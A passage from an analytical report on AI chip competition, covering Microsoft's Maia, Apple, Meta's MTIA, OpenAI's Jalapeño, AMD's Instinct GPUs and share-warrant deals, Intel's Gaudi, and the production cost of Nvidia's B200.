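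Microsoft also expects Maia 300 to produce 40% more tokens per megawatt than "leading GPU-based systems". Engineers have questioned this claim, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026). Its significance depends on which GPUs Microsoft means. A 40% lead over Vera Rubin would be impressive, but SemiAnalysis estimates that a Vera Rubin rack does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the first Blackwell rack, so the same lead over Blackwell would leave Maia 300 far behind Nvidia's current product.

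Microsoft plans to make Maia the main inference system for its own products, in deployments of several gigawatts. A Maia 300 rack draws up to 167 kilowatts, or about 1.7 kilowatts per chip, so each gigawatt would power about 575,000 chips, not counting the power needed for cooling and other overheads. Deployments of that size would put Microsoft in the same class as Amazon, but so far this is only a plan. Peddie notes that Microsoft has not said what share of its AI work Maia will do, and it has named no outside customers.

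For now Microsoft is one of Nvidia's largest customers, and probably the largest. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft provided about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, or roughly $40 billion. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's main AI chips in 2024, more than twice as many as Meta, the next-largest buyer among the hyperscalers. Maia can't easily replace the many Nvidia chips that serve cloud customers, because those customers bring CUDA software. It can replace the GPUs behind Copilot, because Copilot's users never see which chip produces their answers.

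Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company's agreement with OpenAI gives it access to OpenAI's chip work. If OpenAI's chip turns out better than Microsoft's own Maia, Microsoft could build on OpenAI's design.

### Apple

Apple does not sell AI accelerators. It affects demand for Nvidia's chips mainly by running some AI tasks on its customers' devices instead of in data centres.

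Much of this work runs on the Neural Engine, a set of circuits for neural networks inside Apple's main processors. The first version, in the iPhone 8 and iPhone X of 2017, could do 600 billion operations a second and helped the phone recognize its owner's face. The version in the M4 chip of 2024 can do 38 trillion, about 2% of an H100's peak speed.

Memory speed matters more for generating text. The language model that Apple put on its phones in 2024 has about 3 billion weights, compressed to an average of about 3.7 bits each, or 1.4 gigabytes. An iPhone 15 Pro reads its memory at about 51 gigabytes a second, so it can produce at most 37 tokens a second. Apple reported about 30. An H100 reads memory 65 times as fast and can serve many people at once. A phone serves only one person, but that person has already bought the chip and pays for the electricity.

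A model this small can summarize messages or suggest replies, but it can't do the long coding and research tasks that use the most computing power per request. Little of that work is likely to move from Nvidia's chips to phones soon.

Apple sends harder requests to its own servers, a system called Private Cloud Compute that it introduced in June 2024. The servers use Apple's own chips, and Apple says it chose its own hardware so that it could extend the iPhone's security features to the data centre. The first chip was reportedly the M2 Ultra, which was available because Apple already made it for its desktop computers. The M2 Ultra is a poor choice for running the largest models. It can have up to 192 gigabytes of memory, more than twice as much as an H100, but reads it only about a quarter as fast, and it has nothing like NVLink to join dozens of chips into one fast system.

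Apple trained its 2024 models on TPUs, according to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2024). The larger model, for servers, used 8,192 TPU v4 chips, and the smaller one, for devices, used 2,048 of the newer TPU v5p. At 16-bit precision, the first cluster's peak speed matched that of about 2,300 H100s, and the second's matched that of about 950. Both clusters were modest even then, when Meta was training on more than 16,000 H100s.

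Software was not much of an obstacle, since Apple's training program is built on Google's JAX. Apple's report does not criticise Nvidia's chips, but it shows that a large company could train its main models without them. This was two years before Google began delivering TPUs to other companies' data centres in large numbers.

Apple has reportedly bought from Nvidia too. In March 2025 Ananda Baruah, an analyst at Loop Capital, said that Apple was ordering about $1 billion of Nvidia's NVL72 systems, or around 250 racks. Those racks would hold about 18,000 GPUs. Apple did not confirm the order. It would be about a fortieth of Microsoft's estimated spending on Nvidia's products that year.

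The press reported in December 2024 that Apple was developing an AI server chip with Broadcom, code-named Baltra, and aimed to have it ready for mass production in 2026. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware still listed Apple as a possible future Broadcom customer, based on analysts' views, rather than as one of the six customers Broadcom had confirmed. There is no public evidence that Apple has put such a chip into service.

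Apple needs less data-centre computing than the other three. Its capital spending was about $13 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, compared with about $72 billion for Meta and $110 billion for Microsoft in calendar 2025. In January 2026 Apple agreed to base its next models on Google's Gemini, which further reduces its need for training chips. A better server chip would lower Apple's costs and improve privacy but would hardly change Nvidia's market share.

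### Meta

Meta's accelerator is the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA). Meta built the early versions mainly to choose which posts and advertisements to show people on Facebook and Instagram. A recommendation model looks up stored lists of numbers for the user and for each candidate post, then runs a fairly small neural network to predict whether the user will respond. The lookup tables can be enormous but the arithmetic is light, so a chip for this job needs a lot of cheap memory and little power. Most of a large GPU's arithmetic units would sit idle while running such a model.

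In 2022 Meta dropped an in-house inference chip after a small trial and ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs, Reuters later reported. It has since deployed hundreds of thousands of the first MTIA chips to go into wide use, according to Tom's Hardware.

That number overstates how much computing power MTIA provides. The second version, MTIA 200, can do about 354 trillion 8-bit operations a second, 0.18 times as many as an H100. By that measure, half a million of them would equal about 90,000 H100s. In January 2024 Meta said it aimed to have computing power equal to 600,000 H100s by the end of that year, most of it from Nvidia's chips. Still, MTIA does work that Meta would otherwise have to buy processors or GPUs for, and peak speed is a poor measure of a chip that spends much of its time looking things up in memory.

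In March 2026 Meta announced four new versions of its MTIA chip, from MTIA 300 to MTIA 500, for deployment through 2027. These are much larger chips with high-bandwidth memory, and Meta intends the later ones for generative AI. MTIA 400 has 288 gigabytes of memory, which it reads at 9.2 terabytes a second, and performs 6,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, slightly more than a Blackwell GPU. MTIA 500, due in 2027, will have up to 512 gigabytes of memory running at 27.6 terabytes a second, faster than Rubin's.

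Meta plans a new chip about every six months and says that computing speed will increase 25-fold from MTIA 300 to MTIA 500. That figure probably compares MTIA 300's speed in 8-bit arithmetic with MTIA 500's speed in 4-bit arithmetic. MTIA 500 is three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, so 8-bit speed would increase about eightfold.

In SemiAnalysis's *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) wrote in August that neither Meta's nor Microsoft's chip programme had yet succeeded, despite years of work. That is harsh on the recommendation chips, but it seems fair for large language models, where neither company has shown that its own chips handle a large share of the computing.

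Meta is still buying Nvidia's chips while it develops MTIA. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from about 11% in 2024 to 13% in 2025. The 2025 share would be roughly $26 billion, or more than a third of Meta's capital spending. In February 2026 Meta agreed to buy "millions" more of Nvidia's chips in a deal reportedly worth tens of billions of dollars. It has said that MTIA will not replace Nvidia's GPUs, which it uses to train its largest models. Meta also rents Google's TPUs, which do some of the inference work that it wants the new MTIA chips to do.

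### OpenAI

OpenAI was the last of the four to start designing its own chips but has moved fastest. In October 2025 it agreed with Broadcom to deploy 10 gigawatts of its own accelerators, with the first due in the second half of 2026. OpenAI (2026) unveiled the first chip, Jalapeño, in June, when engineering samples were already running AI models in a laboratory. Broadcom does much the same work on Jalapeño as on Google's TPUs, and the manufacturer Celestica helps with boards and racks.

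Broadcom said in September that it had started shipping Jalapeño. CRN reports that Broadcom expects OpenAI to deploy 1.3 gigawatts in 2027 and later more than 5 gigawatts of Jalapeño and its successor. The 2027 figure is 13% of the original contract but would still amount to more than a million chips if the rest of each system draws half as much power as the chip.

Little of this capacity will exist in 2026. OpenAI expected to install only a limited number of systems that year, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Shan and colleagues say that production will increase gradually through 2027, with most of that year's output coming near the end. In early December, OpenAI was still in talks to install about 300 megawatts of the chips in a data centre leased from SB Energy, which is majority-owned by SoftBank, according to The Information's *OpenAI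 in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy*.

The chip itself looks very good. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (August 2026) gives results for three open models, two of them from other companies. The table compares the chip with Nvidia's Blackwell systems. The first three columns show tokens processed per second per kilowatt of the chips' rated power, at each system's most efficient setting. The last two show the fastest speed at which one user could receive an answer.

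| Model | Jalapeño, tokens per kilowatt | Nvidia, tokens per kilowatt | Ratio | Jalapeño, fastest speed for one user | Nvidia, fastest speed for one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 85,448 | 44,960 (GB200) | 1.9 | 1,459 tokens a second | 535 tokens a second |
| DeepSeek R1 | 19,641 | 11,781 (GB300) | 1.7 | 700 tokens a second | 169 tokens a second |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18,195 | 11,862 (GB300) | 1.5 | 694 tokens a second | 182 tokens a second |

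Measuring performance per watt favours Jalapeño, which is rated at 700 watts, half as much as the GB300. On DeepSeek R1, one Jalapeño chip processed about 13,700 tokens a second and one GB300 about 16,500. OpenAI has good reason to prefer the per-watt measure, because it is shorter of electricity than of money or floor space. But a buyer with plenty of power and a limited supply of chips might reasonably choose the GB300.

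OpenAI also reports that Jalapeño did 104 times as much work per kilowatt as the GB300 on DeepSeek R1 when each user received 169 tokens a second. That is the GB300's top speed in the test, which it reaches by serving very few people at once. Few operators would run it that way, so the ratio reflects the GB300's limit more than ordinary costs.

SemiAnalysis watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied the numbers. Each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Shan and colleagues consider this workload much easier to tune for than AgentX, the test on which Trainium3 did well, which is based on real coding sessions. They also think Rubin is the fairer comparison, since it uses the same new generation of memory as OpenAI's chip and reached customers earlier.

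Jalapeño still beat Rubin's early results in output per megawatt and roughly matched them in output per dollar. Nvidia's results used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, but Jalapeño's did not. Shan and colleagues estimate that this technique cuts the cost per token by a factor of three to five, so Jalapeño may improve a good deal. But Nvidia's software for Rubin was also immature and will improve.

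OpenAI says its chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, and that its own AI models helped. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024. Either is very fast, but AI has shortened manufacturing less than design, and volume production will take longer. If most of the 2027 output comes late that year, OpenAI will have needed more than three years from its first hires to get large numbers of chips.

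Jalapeño is not designed for training, and OpenAI has no plans to sell it. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, told Axios that the company will keep using Nvidia and AMD chips. OpenAI has a large contract with AMD and has committed to Amazon's Trainium. Its Nvidia-only campus in Ohio would have more than three times the power of all the Jalapeño chips due in 2027.

### What the late starters lack

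The newest designs have specifications that compare well with Nvidia's. The table shows how fast each chip can read its memory and how much power it needs.

| Chip | Status in December 2026 | Memory speed | Rated power | Memory speed per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 200 | in use | 7 TB a second | 750 watts | 9 TB a second |
| MTIA 400 | announced in March 2026 | 9.2 TB a second | 1,200 watts | 8 TB a second |
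| Jalapeño | first shipments | 15.4 TB a second | 700 watts | 22 TB a second |
| MTIA 500 | due in 2027 | 27.6 TB a second | 1,700 watts | 16 TB a second |
| Nvidia Rubin | shipping in volume | 19.2 TB a second | 1,800 to 2,300 watts | 8 to 11 TB a second |

The best chips in the table, Jalapeño and MTIA 500, are not yet widely available. Nvidia was already selling Rubin in large numbers when Jalapeño was only starting to leave the factory and MTIA 500 was still about a year from wide use. By the time they ship in volume, they will have to compete with Rubin Ultra.

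Manufacturing capacity is hard to get at short notice. In May, Tom's Hardware put Nvidia's share of TSMC's main type of advanced packaging at about 60%, Broadcom's at 15% and AMD's at 11%. Meta and OpenAI share Broadcom's 15% with Google, whose orders are far larger. Microsoft works with a smaller design partner, Marvell.

These companies also lack a chip that can train their largest models. Maia and Jalapeño are inference chips, and Meta uses Nvidia's GPUs for its largest training runs. Even if all three companies succeeded completely at inference, they would still need other companies' chips for training. Google, by contrast, has trained its own models on TPUs for years and has used its researchers' feedback to improve each new version.

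Software used to be the main reason new chips failed, but it has become less of an obstacle for these companies. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to get the three open models running well on Jalapeño within two months, although they were not part of the original plan. One of them needed a type of attention for which OpenAI had no kernels of its own, and Codex wrote them without help from the kernel engineers. Shan and colleagues suggest that CUDA may no longer protect Nvidia at all. They may well be right about companies that run a few models on their own chips, but CUDA still matters for Microsoft's cloud customers.

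Guessing what models will need three years ahead is harder. Microsoft designed Maia 100 before it knew that it would need to serve language models to millions of people, and Meta designed its first chips for recommendation systems. Nvidia has to guess too, but its GPUs can do many kinds of work, and unlike a company that builds chips only for itself, it can sell to other customers if a chip disappoints one of them. Tesla spent years on Dojo, its own training chip, then disbanded the team in August 2025 and kept training on Nvidia's hardware.

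Microsoft and Meta are a threat to Nvidia because they buy so much from it. Epoch AI estimates that together they provided about a third of its data-centre revenue in 2025. If they had moved a quarter of those purchases to their own chips, Nvidia would have lost about 8% of that revenue.

More large buyers may design their own chips. Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it was looking into designing one, according to Axios. If it moved as fast as OpenAI, it would have large numbers of its own chips in late 2029.

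## AMD and Intel: rivals that sell to any buyer

AMD and Intel sell AI accelerators to any buyer, as Nvidia does. AMD's Instinct GPUs probably brought in between $3 billion and $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 3% to 4% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have signed contracts for up to 14 gigawatts of Instinct GPUs. Intel has bought two AI chip companies since 2016 but still sells very few accelerators.

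### From the MI300X to the MI455X

AMD launched the MI300X, its first serious competitor to Nvidia's AI chips, in December 2023. The table compares each of AMD's main Instinct chips with the Nvidia product available at about the same time. AMD's figure comes first in each pair. Peak speeds are in trillions of 8-bit operations a second.

| AMD chip | Nvidia chip | Memory | Memory speed (TB a second) | Peak speed | GPUs joined by fast links |
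|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI300X (December 2023) | H100 | 192 GB / 80 GB | 5.3 / 3.35 | 2,615 / 1,979 | 8 / 8 |
| MI325X (October 2024) | H200 | 256 GB / 141 GB | 6.0 / 4.8 | 2,615 / 1,979 | 8 / 8 |
| MI355X (June 2025) | GB200 | 288 GB / 186 GB | 8.0 / 8.0 | 5,033 / 5,000 | 8 / 72 |
| MI455X (July 2026) | Rubin | 432 GB / 288 GB | 19.6 / 19.2 | 20,000 / about 17,500 | 72 / 72 |

On paper, AMD's chips matched or beat Nvidia's every time, but the release dates make the comparison less favorable to AMD. The H100 had been shipping for more than a year when the MI300X came out. The MI325X reached most of its buyers in 2025, when they could already order Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Epoch AI describes demand for it as unexpectedly weak. Blackwell Ultra, which shipped within months of the MI355X, had the same 288 gigabytes of memory.

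AMD's sales closely followed these launches. Epoch AI estimates that Instinct revenue rose from about $0.7 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $1.8 billion in the fourth. It then fell to around $1 billion in the second quarter of 2025, partly because new US export rules blocked sales of the MI308, a version for China. AMD took an $800 million charge as a result. The MI355X and the slower MI350X raised revenue to about $2 billion in the third quarter.

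### Why the larger memory helped

During inference, a chip has to store working data for users' conversations as well as the model. A model with 70 billion one-byte weights and the same layout as Meta's Llama 3 70B needs about 0.33 megabytes of this data for every token of a conversation (2 × 80 layers × 1,024 numbers × 2 bytes). After loading the weights, an H100 has 10 gigabytes left, enough for seven conversations of 4,000 tokens each, while an MI300X has 122, enough for 93.

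In practice, an operator would split the model across two H100s, which together have room for 68 conversations. To produce one token for every user, the chips must read all the weights and stored conversations. If memory speed is the only limit, the two H100s produce about 2,860 tokens a second, or 1,430 each, while a single MI300X produces about 2,570. AMD's chip therefore produces up to 1.8 times as many tokens a second as each H100 in this example.

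AMD's MI300X was also much cheaper than Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI puts its price at $10,000 to $15,000, with Microsoft paying about $10,000, compared with $25,000 to $32,000 for Nvidia's H100 and H200 in 2024.

The advantage was greatest with models that fit in one AMD server but not in one of Nvidia's. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model needs 810 gigabytes of memory in 16-bit form. A server with eight MI300Xs has 1,536 gigabytes, and one with eight H100s has 640. Meta said in October 2024 that it was serving all live traffic for this model on MI300Xs.

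### Eight GPUs against 72

Until 2026 AMD's fast links joined only the eight GPUs in a server. Each MI300X had a separate link to each of the other seven, and each link carried 64 gigabytes a second in each direction. Nvidia's switches let any two H100s in a server exchange data at 450 gigabytes a second. AMD's arrangement worked reasonably well when all eight GPUs exchanged data at once, but a model running on only two of them left most of the links idle.

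AMD's bigger problem was Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, which suit mixture-of-experts models. AMD's MI355X could reach GPUs outside its own server only through a network connection about 18 times slower than the links in those racks. DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model, came out in January 2025, just as the racks were reaching customers, so AMD lacked the most important new feature when demand for it took off.

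AMD also had few people who knew how to design a rack. In 2025 it bought the server maker ZT Systems for $4.9 billion, kept ZT's roughly 1,000 design engineers and sold ZT's factories to the manufacturer Sanmina.

AMD's Helios rack went on sale in July 2026 with 72 MI455X GPUs and 18 CPUs. It holds 31 terabytes of GPU memory, compared with about 21 in Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, and its GPUs exchange data at about the same speed as Nvidia's. AMD's launch announcement, *AAI 2026* (2026), says Helios produces up to 30% more tokens per dollar than Vera Rubin, but this is AMD's own estimate for one model, based on projected rental prices. Since the two GPUs read memory at nearly the same speed, most of the gain would have to come from a lower price and from the larger memory, which can hold more conversations at once.

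AMD also says the MI455X handles 34 times as many tokens as the MI355X on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The new chip's memory is only about 2.5 times as fast and its peak 4-bit speed is about four times as high, so the rest of the gain must come from the links between GPUs, newer software and the response speeds AMD chose to compare. The 34-fold figure reflects what AMD's customers lacked before Helios at least as much as it reflects the new chip.

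### What independent tests found

SemiAnalysis spent five months testing the MI300X for training and published its results in December 2024. It found so many bugs in AMD's public software that it could not train models without special versions prepared by AMD's engineers. Nvidia's software worked as supplied. The table shows how fast each chip multiplied large matrices of 16-bit numbers.

| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations a second) | Measured speed | Share of peak |
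|---|---|---|---|
| MI300X | 1,307 | about 620 | 47% |
| H100 | 989 | about 720 | 73% |

AMD's MI300X was 14% slower than Nvidia's H100 in training, although its specifications made it 32% faster. Its inference results were better but still disappointing. In the chip's first MLPerf results, in August 2024, eight MI300Xs were slightly slower than eight H100s on a 70-billion-parameter model, even though their memory was 58% faster.

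SemiAnalysis was more positive in May 2025. For some models, companies that owned their chips could produce tokens more cheaply on AMD's than on Nvidia's. Companies that rented almost always did better with Nvidia, because few cloud providers offered AMD's GPUs and the lack of competition kept rental prices high. Google and Amazon don't have this problem, since they run their own clouds.

By July 2026 AMD had fixed most of its 2024 problems. SemiAnalysis was then finding faults mainly in inference across several servers, a harder task that customers had come to ask for.

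AMD says that PyTorch and the two main open serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, ran on the MI455X at launch. It has also started a project with Anthropic to improve ROCm, AMD's software platform, using Claude. OpenAI is tuning its Triton language for the MI455X. These customers have far more experience running large models than AMD does, so their help may be nearly as valuable to AMD as their orders.

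### The OpenAI contract

In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs over several years, starting with 1 gigawatt of the MI450 generation, which includes the MI455X. In return, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy up to 160 million new AMD shares at a fixed price of one cent each.

The shares under OpenAI's warrant vest, or become available, in stages. According to AMD, the first stage comes with the first gigawatt, and the others follow as purchases rise towards six gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach certain targets, and OpenAI must meet technical and commercial milestones. RTÉ reported that the price target for the last stage is $600. At the time of the report, AMD was worth $267 billion, or about $165 a share.

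Because OpenAI pays almost nothing for the shares, the warrant works like a discount on the chips. The size of the discount depends on how much OpenAI spends, how likely the shares are to vest and what they are worth when they do. AMD expected well over $100 billion in revenue from the deal, according to VectorShift's summary of AMD's November 2025 results call. The table assumes exactly $100 billion.

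| Assumption | Value of the shares | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Price before the announcement ($165), half the shares expected to vest | $13 billion | 13% |
| Price before the announcement ($165), all expected to vest | $26 billion | 26% |
| Price on 3 November 2026 ($484), all vest | $77 billion | 77% |
| Price target for the last stage ($600), all vest | $96 billion | 96% |

If OpenAI spends $150 billion, each discount falls by a third.

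The first two rows better reflect what AMD offered because they use the share price at the time. A discount of 13% to 26% is large but not extraordinary for an order of this size. A 26% cut in the cash price would have reduced AMD's adjusted gross margin on these sales from 54% to about 38%. The last two rows show what the offer may end up costing AMD. At $600 a share, OpenAI would get back nearly everything it had paid for the chips.

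AMD's other shareholders would still have done very well in that case. The company would be worth about $1 trillion, and they would own 91% of it, since the contract would add 160 million new shares to the 1.63 billion that AMD (2026) reported in its annual filing. Investors evidently thought the contract was worth more than it cost, because the shares rose 24% on the day of the announcement, adding about $63 billion to AMD's value.

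Under the deal, OpenAI also profits from AMD growth unrelated to OpenAI, which is one weakness for AMD. AMD's shares have risen partly because AI agents need many ordinary server processors, which AMD sells to every large cloud company. The more this demand raises the share price, the more AMD pays for the GPU order.

Meta signed a similar contract in February 2026, again for 6 gigawatts and 160 million shares. According to AMD's filing, reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, Meta's first shares vest when AMD has shipped 1 gigawatt. *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* (Colliander, 2026) cites a Reuters figure of up to $60 billion for Meta's purchases over five years. If that figure is right, Meta's AMD shares, at November's share price, would be worth more than its entire order. But 6 gigawatts should cost Meta and OpenAI roughly the same, so the $60 billion and the $100 billion probably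 cover different things.

Neither Meta nor OpenAI had earned any AMD shares by 26 September 2026. International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026) reports that AMD booked its first charge for the warrants that quarter, $1.1 billion. If both companies received all the shares, together they would own about 16% of AMD. Insider Monkey's *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares* reported in the autumn that the share price had passed the last target, but the customers must still buy the chips to earn the shares.

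AMD revalues the warrants every quarter, so the charge grows when its shares rise, and its finance chief expects larger charges. AMD's adjusted earnings, which analysts usually compare with forecasts, exclude the charge. They therefore reflect AMD's sales to OpenAI and Meta but not the discount.

AMD has also promised to invest in Anthropic, which plans to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of Helios racks, and is investing $1 billion in a Meta share offering (Dina, 2026, *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running*). Nvidia put $3 billion into the same offering. All three of AMD's largest announced GPU contracts came with shares or investment, which makes them weaker evidence that buyers prefer its chips. Bob O'Donnell, an analyst at Technalysis Research, told Reuters that the incentives mattered for some of the sales but that pent-up demand for a serious alternative to Nvidia mattered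 more. Microsoft and Oracle have also installed Helios racks, and neither is known to have received AMD shares in return.

### Sales and deliveries in 2026

AMD's data-centre revenue was $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 97% from a year earlier (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). This includes sales of EPYC server processors as well as AI chips, and AMD does not publish separate figures for the two.

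AMD's other statements still allow a rough estimate of Instinct revenue. Epoch AI puts it at $1.7 billion to $2.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, which leaves $1.9 billion to $2.6 billion for the rest of the data-centre business, mostly processors. AMD says server processor sales have more than doubled since then, so they came to at least $3.9 billion to $5.3 billion. That leaves at most $3.3 billion to $4.7 billion for Instinct. AMD's accelerator revenue was therefore growing quickly, but more slowly than its processor revenue and no faster than Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which roughly doubled over about the same period.

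Helios had barely begun to add to AMD's sales. AMD started shipping the MI455X in volume during the quarter, and Kovar reports that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle brought their first racks online quickly. AMD has not said how many it delivered. In July it said that OpenAI would start bringing Helios online in the fourth quarter and speed up deployment through 2027.

AMD forecasts much higher revenue for the following quarters. *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장"* (박, 2026) reports that AMD expects total revenue of about $17 billion in the fourth quarter, up from $13.4 billion. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, expects revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027 and data centres to provide about 80% of that year's total. If revenue for 2026 is about $52 billion, data centres would bring in at least $75 billion in 2027.

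AMD also expects customers to install roughly 3 gigawatts of its systems in 2027. At the OpenAI contract's implied price of about $17 billion a gigawatt, those systems would bring in about $50 billion. That would leave about $25 billion of AMD's forecast data-centre sales to come from processors, so the two forecasts are consistent. AMD's data-centre sales for all of 2027 would still be smaller than Nvidia's $107.6 billion for a single quarter of 2026.

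AMD plans to release the MI500 series in 2027 and the MI600 series in 2028, matching Nvidia's yearly cycle. It has also agreed to buy Taalas, a start-up that makes chips for very fast inference. This resembles Nvidia's deal with Groq.

### Intel's changes of direction

Intel bought the start-up Nervana in August 2016, reportedly for about $400 million, hoping to replace GPUs with chips designed only for neural networks. Nervana's first chip never went on general sale. Intel introduced its successor for training, the NNP-T, in November 2019 and dropped it within three months.

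In December 2019 Intel paid about $2 billion for another AI chip company, Habana Labs, an Israeli start-up whose Gaudi chip was already working. Gaudi combines large units for matrix multiplication with small programmable cores. It also has built-in Ethernet connections, so customers can link many chips without buying a special network. Amazon offered Gaudi in its cloud from 2021. Gaudi 2 followed in 2022 and Gaudi 3 in 2024.

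Meanwhile another part of Intel was developing large GPUs for supercomputers and AI. The first, Ponte Vecchio, arrived years late, and Intel cancelled its successor, Rialto Bridge, in March 2023. Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues say in *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025) that Intel gave up these GPUs because Gaudi had gained good traction.

Gaudi's sales don't support such a favourable view. Intel missed its modest 2024 sales target of $500 million. Pat Gelsinger, then chief executive, blamed the change from Gaudi 2 to Gaudi 3 and software that was hard to use. Intel then aimed to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, worth about $3 billion, according to Epoch AI. But in mid-2025, Intel wrote off $361 million of unsold Gaudi stock.

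Falcon Shores was supposed to unite Intel's two lines. Intel announced it in 2022 as a combination of processor and GPU, removed the processor in 2023 and postponed it to 2025. In January 2025 it decided to use the chip only for internal testing. Michelle Johnston Holthaus, then one of Intel's two interim chief executives, said the company had learned from Gaudi that customers need a complete rack as well as a chip. Intel now plans to offer such a rack with a later product, Jaguar Shores.

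Lip-Bu Tan became Intel's chief executive in March 2025 and told staff that year that it was too late for the company to catch up in training. Intel turned to inference and in October 2025 announced Crescent Island, a GPU with 160 gigabytes of the cheaper memory used in phones and laptops. This memory is much slower than HBM, so the chip won't compete with Rubin for the largest models, but it avoids the HBM shortage and can run in ordinary air-cooled servers. Intel planned to send samples to customers in the second half of 2026. An August 2026 review of Nvidia's rivals by 财联社 describes Intel's success with accelerators as limited.

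Intel's repeated changes of architecture did the most damage. Between 2016 and 2025 it developed or sold Xeon Phi, Nervana's chips, Gaudi and its own GPUs, and programs tuned for one of them did not run well on the next. Each change also worsened the software and timing problems. Intel's engineers had to start again on kernels and compilers, and customers had little reason to tune code for a chip with no successor. Gaudi 3 buyers knew that Falcon Shores would use a different design, because Intel had announced it two years earlier.

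### Nvidia's investment in Intel

Nvidia agreed in September 2025 to buy $5 billion of Intel shares at $23.28 each. It completed the purchase that December, receiving about 215 million shares, or roughly 4% of the company. The US government had taken a stake of about 10% a few weeks before the agreement, when Intel was short of money for its factories.

Under the agreement, Intel will design server processors for Nvidia that connect directly to Nvidia GPUs through NVLink. Intel will also make PC chips that include Nvidia graphics. The agreement doesn't cover Intel's own accelerators or commit Nvidia to making its GPUs in Intel's factories.

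Intel gained Nvidia as a customer for its processors, but those sales will grow only if Nvidia's racks sell well. The agreement could also hurt AMD. Many companies run software written for x86, the instruction set that Intel's and AMD's processors share, and Nvidia's own server processors use a different one. With Intel's processors, Nvidia can offer those companies an x86 rack without buying from AMD.

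### What a merchant rival needs

AMD and Intel both tried to undercut the H100 in 2024, with very different results. The GPU prices in the table are Epoch AI's estimates, and the Gaudi 3 price is one-eighth of Intel's list price for a set of eight.

| | AMD MI300X | Intel Gaudi 3 | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First available | late 2023 | late 2024 | late 2022 |
| Memory | 192 GB | 128 GB | 80 GB |
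| Memory speed | 5.3 TB a second | 3.7 TB a second | 3.35 TB a second |
| Peak 8-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | 2,615 | 1,835 | 1,979 |
| Price | $10,000 to $15,000 | about $15,600 | $25,000 to $32,000 |
| Maker's AI chip revenue, 2024 | over $5 billion | under $0.5 billion | about $100 billion |

AMD and Intel both offered chips with more memory than Nvidia's for roughly half the price or less. Nvidia still sold about twenty times as much as AMD, which sold at least ten times as much as Intel. A low price and good specifications were not enough to win most of the market, though they may have persuaded Microsoft and Meta to try AMD's chip.

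AMD's lead over Intel came partly from better hardware and an earlier launch, but software compatibility between chip generations probably mattered more in the long run. AMD's MI325X, like Intel's Gaudi 3, was late and sold poorly. AMD recovered within a year because the MI355X ran largely the same software, while Intel had no compatible chip to follow Gaudi 3. AMD's HIP language can also imitate CUDA because AMD's GPUs are similar enough to Nvidia's, whereas Gaudi needs different kinds of kernels.

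AMD is now taking the same kind of risk with the MI455X, which has a new instruction set. Developers will have to retune the fastest kernels, but programs written in HIP, Triton or PyTorch should carry over, so the break in compatibility is far less severe than any of Intel's.

A company that sells chips to any buyer has to support many more models than one that makes chips for itself. OpenAI could launch its Jalapeño chip with only a few models running well. AMD needs new open models to work soon after release, on servers from HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro, for customers who may have no kernel engineers. Those four companies were due to start shipping AMD's Helios systems in the fourth quarter of 2026.

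AMD depends more than it may appear on buyers that don't design their own chips, because its largest customers are also developing alternatives. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft have their own inference chips, and Anthropic is considering one. Nvidia faces the same threat, but its revenue from data-centre customers other than hyperscalers was $47.5 billion in its latest quarter, more than five times AMD's entire data-centre revenue.

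## What a custom chip saves, and how Nvidia can respond on price

Nvidia sells its B200 GPU for nearly six times what the chip costs to make, so a large buyer can save a lot by designing its own. Much of that saving disappears if the custom chip is slow or late. Nvidia could cut its prices by almost half and still match AMD's gross margin. However, it plans to raise them in early 2027 because memory has become much more expensive and customers want more chips than it can supply.

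### What a B200 costs to make

The breakdown below comes from Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. The last row is the remainder.

| Part | Cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM), 192 gigabytes | $2,900 | 45% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Loss from packages that fail | $1,000 | 16% |
| Two processor dies | $900 | 14% |
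| Power parts, circuit board, assembly and testing | about $500 | 8% |

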